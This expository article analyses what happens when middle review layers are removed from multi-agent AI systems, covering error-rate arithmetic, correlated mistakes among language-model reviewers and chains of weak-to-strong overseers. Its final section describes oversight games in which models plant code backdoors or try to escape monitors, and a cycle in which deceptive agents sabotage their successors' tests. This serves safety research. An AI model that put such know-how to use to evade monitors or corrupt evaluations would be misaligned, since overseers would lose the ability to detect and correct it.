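# Removing middle layers of oversight when AI agents supervise AI agents

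## What a middle layer of review does in a system of AI agents

In a system of AI agents, a review layer is a step where an agent, a program or a person checks work and can pass it, return it, block it or escalate it. A middle layer is a review layer between the agents that do the work and the final authority, who decides that the work is finished and is accountable for it. Builders add middle layers to catch mistakes and often remove them later to save time and money. How a removal affects those mistakes depends on what the layer was doing, and most middle layers do several jobs at once.

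### Agents and how builders connect them

These agents run on large language models, which on their own can only produce text. As Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, a model acts by writing a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a database. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next prompt. The agent repeats this cycle, called a reason-and-act loop, until it judges the task complete.

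Writers disagree about what a system needs before it counts as an agent. Some require tools, and others require planning or some control over the order of steps. Weber counts any component that takes a prompt and gives a response. This loose definition suits the study of oversight because many reviewing agents only read and give a verdict. Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists reviewers and critics among the roles that typically have no tools.

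A worker is an agent that carries out a task and does not supervise other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among workers and collects their results. Orchestrators and workers can be arranged in a few standard ways.

In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next in a fixed order. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives MetaGPT and ChatDev as examples, two systems that produce software by passing it through a series of specialist roles. A reviewer adds a step to the chain, and the agents after it have to wait until it finishes.

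In a star arrangement, every message goes through one central orchestrator. The reviewer, like any worker, deals only with the orchestrator, which sends it a draft, gets a verdict back and decides what to do about it. The reviewer therefore has only as much power as the rules for acting on its verdicts give it. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes a report that passes through a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic. Under its decision guide, the work goes back if the critic has found major errors and can finish if the critic has approved it.

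In a tree, the orchestrator at the root hands parts of the task to manager agents, each of which runs its own group of workers. Workers return their results to their manager, which passes results up to the orchestrator. A worker that cannot solve a problem can escalate it, which means passing it to its manager for a decision. A manager that only splits tasks and forwards results adds a level to the tree but does not review the work.

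(There are also meshes, in which agents talk to each other directly. A mesh has no fixed route to the top, so it has no obvious place for a middle layer.)

Diagrams of these systems can omit the reviewers. Weber describes guardrail agents, which check other agents' inputs and outputs against safety rules, access rights or legal requirements and block or change any that violate them. Weber does not count these agents as part of the architecture because builders can add them to any of the arrangements without altering it.

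### One report on three levels

AI systems in finance commonly combine a planner, an executor and a verifier, according to *Agents in the Wild* (2026). A bank might want a report on a retailer before lending it money. Four workers draft the report. One finds figures in the retailer's filings, one calculates ratios and growth rates, one compares the retailer with its competitors, and one writes the text. A reviewer, which could be an agent or an accountant, is the middle layer above them. The top layer consists of an orchestrator, which assigned the four parts and assembles the report, and the bank's lending director, who signs it.

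The comparison worker now sets the retailer's 2025 figure beside a competitor's 2024 figure. The arithmetic is correct and the paragraph reads well, so an orchestrator that receives only the paragraph can't tell that anything is wrong. A reviewer that opens the two filings can see that the years differ. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, examined 190 failed runs by financial agents and found one that had compared Walmart and Tesla across different fiscal years. When people talk about review, they usually mean detecting faults like these.

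The reviewer can then fix the faulty comparison itself or return the paragraph with a note. Fixing it is quicker, but the reviewer has then written something that no one on its own level has checked. Returning it takes another round. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists this kind of repeated refinement, called evaluator-optimizer, among the three most common patterns in production. The loop needs a way to end. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Salesforce in which a reviewer one tier up returns failed work with feedback. If the work fails a second time, it moves up a tier to a more capable model, and in the end to a person.

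The reviewer also filters discrepancies. Suppose the calculation worker reports ten rounding differences and one missing filing. The reviewer settles the rounding differences and sends only the missing filing to the lending director. The director has ten fewer discrepancies to read, but depends on the reviewer to choose the right one to send.

Summarising is closely tied to filtering. In the Salesforce system, each level keeps a short file that summarises the level below, and the agent in charge may read at most forty lines of any log or source. Higher levels can't see anything the summary leaves out. Nijkamp and colleagues exempt verdicts that end an experiment, which are passed up in full because compression would hide them.

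A middle layer can also resolve conflicts between workers. In one run that Guan and colleagues examined, the agent calculated that a division of Caterpillar made up 19.1% of revenue, using the whole company's revenue as the denominator. It should have used the revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both denominators. With four workers on a report, both percentages could easily appear on different pages, and someone would have to choose between them. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) describes a design in which a summariser agent compares the specialists' outputs, resolves their disagreements and forms the final answer.

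The last job is to hold responsibility. If the bank lends on a wrong figure, people will ask who approved it. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* (May 2026) announces ready-made agents for work such as closing the monthly books and auditing statements, with users reviewing and approving the output before it goes to a client or is filed with a regulator. An accountant in the middle layer can be held responsible for that approval. An agent in the same role can record its approval, but the bank cannot dismiss it and a court cannot fine it, so someone else has to be responsible.

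### Misses, escapes and false alarms

Say the draft contains 100 figures, of which 20 are faulty and 80 are sound.

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of faulty items that it passes as sound. If it passes 5 of the 20 faulty figures, its miss rate is 25%.

The escape rate is the share of faulty items that pass every review layer. If the lending director catches 2 of those 5, then 3 of the original 20 end up in the signed report, an escape rate of 15%. The miss rate describes only a single reviewer, so a system with a mediocre reviewer can still have a low escape rate. How much another reviewer lowers the escape rate depends largely on whether the reviewers miss the same figures.

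The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that a reviewer blocks or returns. If the reviewer sends back 8 of the 80 sound figures, the rate is only 10%, but about a third of the 23 figures returned to the workers (15 faulty and 8 sound) have nothing wrong with them. Each of those 8 adds a round of unnecessary work, and a worker told to fix a correct figure may well introduce an error.

Real reviewers sometimes abstain instead of approving or rejecting, as the checker that Guan and colleagues built can do when the evidence is insufficient. An abstention on a sound figure holds up the report about as much as a rejection does, so anyone counting false alarms has to state whether they include abstentions.

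### Four changes that people confuse

When a company announces that it has removed a reviewer, it may have made any of four quite different changes.

It may have deleted the layer. In that case, the four workers' drafts go straight to the orchestrator, and the reviewer's six jobs go undone unless someone else takes them on.

It may have merged the layer into the orchestrator, which now checks the drafts as well as handing out the work. This is tempting in a star layout, where messages pass through the orchestrator. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that a supervisor which intercepts every message is a natural checkpoint. *FinCom* (2026) describes an investment-research system that has a separate risk agent and encourages its specialists to challenge each other, but the supervisor interprets the request, splits it up, routes the parts to the specialists and writes the final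 synthesis.

Merging is a problem because the orchestrator then checks the work against its own plan. If it requested the competitor's 2024 figure by mistake, the draft matches the request and passes. The orchestrator also has less room for the material it needs to check, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and, as Roitman notes, a central manager already has to fit the state of the whole project into that space.

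A company may also have replaced a human reviewer with an AI agent, which keeps the layer in place. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building such systems, lets a workflow pause until a person has approved an agent's use of a tool. If an agent took over the approvals, the flow chart would look the same, but the review would be faster and cheaper and would fail on different items. A reviewing agent that runs on the same model as the workers may overlook the mistakes they tend to make. Correlated errors are mistakes that several agents or reviewers make on the same items more often than chance would predict. A language model is less likely to share them with an accountant than with another language model.

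Finally, the company may have replaced judgement with a fixed test, a program that applies a written rule. Roitman ranks compilers and test suites above AI judges for reliability, since argument cannot change their results, and keeps human experts as the gold standard for high-stakes decisions. But a fixed test covers only what somebody thought to write down. For example, a program that re-runs a report's calculations will pass a report that uses revenue from the wrong year. Guan and colleagues used a language model to sort their 190 failed runs by cause. Only two involved errors in arithmetic, signs or accounting identities, while 145 involved evidence that was missing or wrong, or that did not support the answer. Re-running the calculations would not catch most of these failures. No person validated the model's labels, so the exact counts deserve some caution, though the gap is very wide.

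Guan and colleagues wrote better tests, which compare an agent's figures with filing dates, reporting periods, units and standard definitions. But a language model first has to judge which figure, period and unit the agent meant, and if it judges wrongly, the test checks the wrong thing.

Many systems deliberately combine rules with AI judgement. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) describes a verifier agent that applies rules to formatting and citations, and AI judgement to the depth of the research. A judgement can also become a test. In the Salesforce system, a worker that was supposed to watch a running job stopped before the job did, which can leave a machine idle. After this first happened, a rule against it was added to every worker's instructions. After the second time, Nijkamp and colleagues report, the rule became a software guard that prevents such a worker from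 stopping early.

### Why builders add layers and why they remove them

One reason to add a reviewer is that agents tend to praise their own work even when a human would find it obviously mediocre, as an Anthropic engineer writes in a March 2026 post on long-running coding agents. A separate evaluator is also lenient at first, but the engineer found it far easier to make that evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

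Project size is another reason to have a middle layer. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes the lone orchestrator as a single point of failure and a potential bottleneck, and cites this kind of strain as a reason to add mid-level managers on large projects. Human organisations face the same limit on span of control, the number of subordinates one supervisor oversees directly. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a clear chain of command makes accountability simpler. Roitman is more selective, and thinks a separate critic is worth its overhead mainly where mistakes are hard to reverse or a single agent cannot reliably reach the required quality.

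The case for removing a middle layer starts with that overhead. Having a reviewer read everything it reviews costs money and holds up the work. A manager added to relieve the orchestrator can become the next bottleneck. Summaries leave out details, and false alarms send workers back to recheck figures that were right.

A layer of review can also become unnecessary. The Anthropic engineer who called an early version of the system "bulky, slow, and expensive" argues that every component around a model reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. A reviewer that was useful with last year's worker agents may find few errors in the work of newer ones.

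To learn whether it does, someone has to run an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes. The engineer first removed several parts at once, could not tell which had mattered, and switched to removing one at a time. Even that may be too coarse for a middle layer. Removing the reviewer from the lending report removes the date check, the summary and the filter, so if the next report is worse, any of the three could be the reason.

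## How many errors one more reviewer catches

A fault escapes only if every reviewer that sees it passes it. Removing a middle layer therefore lets through the faults that this layer would have caught and the remaining layers would miss. These can be far fewer than the faults the layer catches today.

### Reviewers in series

Take three reviewers that read the same work one after another, each with a miss rate of 40%. If 100 items are faulty, the first reviewer passes 40 of them. The second passes 40% of those, which leaves 16, and the third leaves 6.4. The escape rate is the product of the miss rates, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. For n reviewers with miss rates m₁, m₂ and so on, it is

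m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same product for layers of security, provided the layers fail independently. For reviewers, independence means that a faulty item that one reviewer missed is no more likely than any other faulty item to get past the next.

Without the middle reviewer, 16 faults escape instead of 6.4, so the layer prevents 9.6 escapes. The middle reviewer receives 40 faults and passes 16, so its log would show 24 catches, but the last reviewer would have caught 14.4 of those anyway. A company that judges the layer by its log will overestimate the number of escapes it prevents by a factor of 2.5.

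The product of the layers' failure rates shrinks quickly as layers are added, which explains much of the appeal of layering. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) starts from a safety technique that fails one time in a hundred. Five such techniques, if independent, would all fail one time in ten billion.

Suppose that none of the three reviewers can detect 30 of the 100 faults. In the lending report, these might be errors in the retailer's own filings, which checking against the filings would not reveal. Each reviewer catches six in seven of the other 70 faults, or 60 of the 100, so testing the reviewers one at a time would still show a catch rate of 60%. About 30.2 faults now get past three layers and about 31.4 get past two. Removing the middle layer therefore lets through 1.2 more faults, compared with 9.6 before.

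Telling these two situations apart requires measuring each reviewer on the items that earlier reviewers missed. Whether or not the reviewers are independent, the escape rate is exactly the first reviewer's miss rate, times the second's miss rate on what the first missed, times the third's miss rate on what both missed. With 30 invisible faults, those rates are 40%, 79% and 96%. The third reviewer misses so many, despite being as good as the first, because almost all the faults that reach it are ones it can't detect.

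Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, made this kind of measurement on a set of proposed agent actions, 560 of which a reviewer ought to block. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of them should together have missed 1.1%. They missed 5.2%, which means that the second judge passed about half of what the first had passed. By Yang's measure the pair was worth about 1.3 independent judges. (Nobody was adapting the actions to fool the judges, so the figure says little about a determined attacker.)

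### Vetoes and confirmations

In these examples, any one reviewer can stop an item. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two approval rules in a model of organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy it needs approval from only one member.

Both error rates follow from the same reasoning as before. Suppose every reviewer has miss rate m and false alarm rate f, and their errors are independent.

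Assume that each reviewer in a hierarchy of n independently misses a faulty item with probability m and rejects a sound one with probability f. A faulty item escapes only if all n reviewers miss it, so the escape rate is mⁿ. A sound item passes only if all n approve it, which has probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the hierarchy stops a share 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of sound items.

In a polyarchy, a faulty item is stopped only if all n reviewers catch it, so the escape rate is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. A sound item is lost only if all n reviewers raise a false alarm, which has probability fⁿ.

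*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the model to committees in which at least k of n members must approve. If each member approves an item with probability p, the probability that the committee accepts it is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members from n. For a faulty item p is m, and for a sound one it is 1 − f. A hierarchy requires every member to approve (k = n), and a polyarchy requires only one (k = 1).

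With a miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Faulty items that escape | Sound items stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 16% | 19% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 6.4% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| Two reviewers, one approval is enough | 64% | 1% |
| Three reviewers, one approval is enough | 78.4% | 0.1% |

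Adding a layer with a veto lowers the escape rate and raises the false alarm rate, and each further layer prevents fewer escapes per false alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are faulty, and each layer stops 60% of the faulty items it receives and 10% of the sound ones. The first layer prevents 60 escapes and stops 90 sound items, so it is worth adding if an escape does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. The second prevents 24 escapes and stops 81 more sound items, which raises that threshold to 3.4. The third prevents 9.6 and stops 73, which raises it to 7.6. The threshold rises because each layer receives a smaller proportion of faulty items than the one before, so a larger share of what it stops is sound.

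That calculation leaves out the effort of reading, which makes every layer look better than it is. It also treats a stopped item as a loss, as Sah and Stiglitz do with rejected projects, but an agent system usually returns the item for another round, which loses less. Correcting for both doesn't change the general lesson of their model, that stricter rules suit work that is often bad or where a bad item does a lot of damage.

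A single reviewer can also miss fewer faults but reject more correct work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could tell correct programs from faulty ones. When the prompt also asked GPT-4o to explain its verdicts, it accepted none of the faulty programs in two of the three test sets, but it rejected more of the correct ones. A reviewer that misses very few faults may therefore still be a poor middle layer if it rejects too much correct work.

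A confirming layer has the opposite effect from a veto. The system stops an item only if a second reviewer agrees with the first reviewer's alarm, as in the two-stage classifier in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. An item passes if either reviewer passes it, which makes the pair a small polyarchy. In the table, false alarms fall from 10% to 1% and escapes rise from 40% to 64%. The second reviewer also has less to read than one with a veto, because it reads only the 150 of 1,000 items that the first flagged instead of the 850 that the first passed.

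Removing a confirming layer therefore makes a system stricter, so it catches more faults but also holds up more sound work. The removal would look like an improvement to someone who counted only missed faults, and like a mistake to someone who counted only interruptions.

Under a mixed rule, a third reviewer can read only the items on which two others disagree. This gives the same outcome as requiring two approvals out of three, with less reading. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites work by Christensen and Knudsen on intermediate forms like these, which can reach combinations of the two error rates that no pure hierarchy or polyarchy can, but need more reviewers.

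### How often language models make the same mistakes

Every figure in the table assumes independent errors, but there were good reasons to doubt that assumption long before language models. In 1986 Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence predicts, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested for the same effect in programs written by twelve language models, covering 224 problems in five programming languages. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote among five of those programs gave less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have given.

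*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. It uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

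A reviewer will tend to approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated those less accurate than itself because it counted their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

However, random picking underestimates how often two unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer, because some questions have one wrong option that tempts almost everybody. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates chance agreement for each pair from how all the other models answered the same question. This correction helps show whether two models are really alike, but it matters less to a bank with two reviewers, since a fault that every model misses gets past both of them whatever the cause.

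Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for something else. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions simply because both are usually right. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the agreement two independent models of the same accuracy would show, so a CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies. The observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

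Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen2.5 model 41%.

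Both teams also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. The size of the effect varied in Kim and colleagues' data. On HELM, a model's accuracy made more difference to how often its wrong answers matched another model's than sharing a developer did, but on the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer made more difference. These are correlations across existing models, and nobody has shown what causes them. If the pattern continues, upgrading every reviewer in a system will mean that each one misses fewer errors, but a larger share of the errors it still misses will be ones the others miss too.

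Work from 2026 has turned these similarities into numbers of reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. A standard formula converts k judges with average correlation r into an effective number of independent ones:

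k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For Kohli's panel this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" are debatable. But the result was similar, at 2.0, on a different test with definite answers.

Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

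The study closest to a review layer is *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), which combines Sah and Stiglitz's model with measured errors. Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions, each already known to be sound or faulty, and collected 174,384 votes. When the same model voted again on the same item, the median correlation was 1.00. Between openly available models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. These correlations are between underlying scores that Li and Hai infer from the votes, so they run higher than Kohli's, which are calculated directly from the verdicts.

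With a correlation of 0.6, their model predicts more escapes in the example at the start of this section. Three reviewers that each miss 40% of 100 faults now let about 19 through, and two let about 26 through. The three reviewers miss about three times as many faults as they would if their errors were independent, but the middle one still catches six or seven that the other two miss. With a correlation of 1, 40 faults escape however many reviewers there are.

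Li and Hai also prove that any positive correlation pushes a hierarchy's escape rate above mⁿ. Some faults are harder to see than others, and the escape rate is an average over all of them. With the 30 invisible faults, 30% of the items have a miss rate of 1 and the rest have a rate of one in seven. Cubing each item's miss rate and then averaging gives 0.302, whereas cubing the average miss rate gives 0.064. A similar calculation applies to false alarms. When reviewers with vetoes object to the same sound items, they stop fewer sound items in total than independent reviewers would. A confirming layer that shares the first reviewer's false alarms also removes fewer of them than an independent layer would.

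Sah and Stiglitz wrote in 1988 that if evaluation were free, an organisation could easily reach perfect decisions by adding evaluators. This depends on the evaluators making errors independently. In Li and Hai's model, if a single reviewer errs on 20% of items, an unlimited panel of such reviewers deciding by majority would still err on about 14% when the correlation between them is 0.6.

### What a reviewer from another model family gains

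The clearest gain comes from not using the same model twice. Also choosing the reviewer from a different family (a group of related models, usually from one developer, such as Llama or Qwen) seems to add less.

In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family after adjusting for the task and for how capable the models were. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear effect. It had small models make rough numerical estimates and measured a correlation of 0.59 between different models. *Hidden Clones* (2026), however, found a family effect among 17 models that answer questions about images, with correlations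 averaging 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them.

Experiments in which one model checks another's work give more support for using a checker from a different model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. It measured a checker's gain as the share of correct answers among those the checker accepts, minus the share of correct answers overall. If a worker is right 70% of the time and 80% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is ten percentage points. For the strongest models, gains were largest when the checker came from another family, smaller when it came from the same family, and close to zero when a model checked itself.

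Similarity between the checker and the worker seems to matter more than whether they belong to the same model family. Even when the two came from different families, the checker accepted more wrong answers if its own solutions looked like the worker's. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, where a solution is often easier to check than to find. It helped least on questions of fact, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the worker. Lu and colleagues suspect that self-checking adds so little for recent models because they already check while they work. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models and in 1–2% of those from two older families.

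*Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge all six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images. Every judge was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjusting for how readily each judge accepted mistakes in general and how convincing each model's errors were.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the 150 errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%. Independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found 64%, so the two models missed the same errors more often than independent reviewers would.

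The 14-point gain is easy to overinterpret. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, at 52% against 57% on the items where Song could compare them, and the difference could be chance. GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. For code, the original model in a fresh session had the best balance of correct findings and false alarms, while outside models did better on the tutorials. Song also used an unaudited program to match findings to planted errors, and the 14-point figure comes from some of the higher-scoring runs.

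A reviewer that runs on the same model as the worker can still be useful if it has something the worker lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several possibilities, including other attempts at the same task to compare, a source to look up for a particular claim, and a checklist drawn from past failures. In the lending example, a reviewer that would have mixed up the years itself can still catch the mistake by opening both filings.

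The added reviewer can also be a rule-based program. Yang paired an AI judge with one that checks proposed actions against 174 written rules. Alone, the program missed 13.4% of the actions it should have stopped and was a worse reviewer than the judge. Together they missed 1.3%, a quarter of what two AI judges missed and almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent.

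## Chains of overseers between a weak supervisor and a strong agent

The reviewers discussed so far all read the same work, so any of them could stop a fault that the others had missed. A middle layer can also serve a different purpose. If an agent is too capable for a trusted model to supervise directly, a chain of intermediate overseers might bridge the gap. A weak but trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that goes well, people trust the stronger model too, and it supervises one that is stronger still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight. (Scalable oversight is a general name for methods by which weaker systems supervise stronger ones.)

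Each overseer in a chain examines a different system, so no other overseer checks for what it missed. Adding an overseer makes every step smaller and easier, but it also adds a step that can fail. Removing one can therefore make the chain either more or less reliable.

### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues model each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, usually the more capable of the two, which tries to get away with it. They measure ability with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win:

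Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24% of games, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%.

Every model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It also has two ratings for each game, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model plays as well as possible. They saw all three phases in a simple counting game, then had 14 models play four games that resemble oversight.

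In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) talk and vote to find the one secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models defending opposite answers to a question and picks a side. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a working program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong answer on one input the Houdini chooses, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company spends five simulated months trying to escape while a monitor tries to contain it, and a third model narrates events and decides who won.

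General capability helped Guards more than Houdinis in every game except Backdoor Code. In that game, more capable Houdinis produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no more likely to get past a Guard than the working backdoors of less capable Houdinis.

Engels and colleagues calculated how often chains would succeed if skill kept following the fitted lines. They set the gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini at 400 points of general rating and chose the number of steps that gave the best odds. The chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. In the other games, success falls towards zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, according to the team's blog post, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*.

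These percentages are rough extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, well short of 400. The models never played a whole chain, only single steps, and the Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to. The highest-rated model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current agents.

### The best number of steps

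The paper's chains divide the total gap into equal steps. The first Guard faces a Houdini one step above it. If the Guard wins, that Houdini becomes the trusted Guard for the next step, and so on up to the target. The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the Guard's chances of winning at each step.

A simplified model shows how this plays out. It applies the paper's formula to round numbers picked for illustration, not measured in any of the four games. Suppose the total gap is 800 points and the game favours overseers by 400 points, so that an overseer beats an opponent of equal general ability ten times out of eleven. It then wins a step of g points with probability

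1 ÷ (1 + 10^((g − 400) ÷ 400))

| Steps | Size of each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 267 | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% | 9% |

Going from one step to two raises the chance of winning each step from 9% to 50%, which more than makes up for having to win twice. Going from four steps to eight raises it only from 76% to 85%, which is too little to make up for having to win eight times instead of four. However small the steps become, an overseer still loses one game in eleven to an equal, so a long enough chain will almost certainly fail at some step, and a chain of twenty steps is no more likely to succeed than a single step.

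Removing layers therefore lowers success when a chain has fewer steps than the best number and raises it when a chain has more. Removing the only intermediate overseer from a two-step chain cuts success from 25% to 9%. Removing one of the three intermediate overseers from a four-step chain cuts it from 33% to 32% if the other two are then spaced evenly. But a company may well leave the other two where they were, so that one overseer faces a 400-point step and success falls to 29%. Removing a layer from an eight-step chain in the same way raises success from 27% to 28%.

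The best number of steps depends heavily on the overseers' built-in advantage. Without one, oversight across a gap of 800 points succeeds 1.0% of the time with one step, 0.8% with two and 0.3% with four, so every intermediate overseer lowers the success rate. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is then best whatever the gap, provided that Guards and Houdinis gain equally from general ability. They also show that as the advantage grows very large, the best number of steps approaches the gap multiplied by ln(10) ÷ 400, or about one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 800, that is between four and five steps.

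In three of the real games, Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do, so later steps favour the overseer more, and the best number of steps rises with the gap in ability between supervisor and agent. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gain more, and two steps are best only over a limited range of gaps. Beyond that range, a single step is best again.

Even a chain with the best number of steps may fail too often. Engels and colleagues compare their results with the US safety goal for nuclear reactors, which allows core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. For a four-step chain to fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, each step could fail only about once in 40,000. A developer would also have to repeat the process as models improve, and a chain that works 90% of the time will more likely than not fail at least once in seven attempts.

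### Whether one failure ruins the chain

Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success assumes that one failed step makes the whole chain fail. This is plausible if the model that wrongly passes its check is deceptive, because it then judges the next one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes a "misalignment cycle" in which agents with bad goals influence the training of their successors or sabotage the tests that should expose them.

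People could break such a cycle by inspecting the strongest agents directly, but they see very little of what those agents do. Pistillo and colleagues collect figures Anthropic has published about its internal agents. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, after other software has filtered and summarised the flags. With so little inspection, people could easily miss a failure in the middle of the chain.

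Honest mistakes, by contrast, don't all carry over in weak-to-strong training, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers. The strong model can therefore end up better than its teacher. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* adds that the effect is stronger when training proceeds in stages, with each model teaching the next.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested such a chain on chess puzzles, with and without its middle layers. When a small model that solved 6.9% of the puzzles taught the largest model directly, the largest model solved 38.1%. When each trained model taught the next larger one instead, the largest model solved 39.1%, a difference small enough to be noise. The researchers then used a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each answer was right, and trained only on the answers it rated highest.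 With this filter, direct teaching reached 44.1% and the chain reached 48.2%.

Removing the intermediate teachers therefore lowered performance by one percentage point without the filter and by four with it. Errors clearly did not multiply as the Elo model would suggest. But the filter was trained on puzzles with known solutions, so the chain that gained most had outside information about which answers were correct. Also, none of the teachers was trying to mislead its student. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) raises the further worry that a strong model that outperforms its weak supervisor might also be exploiting that supervisor's limits.

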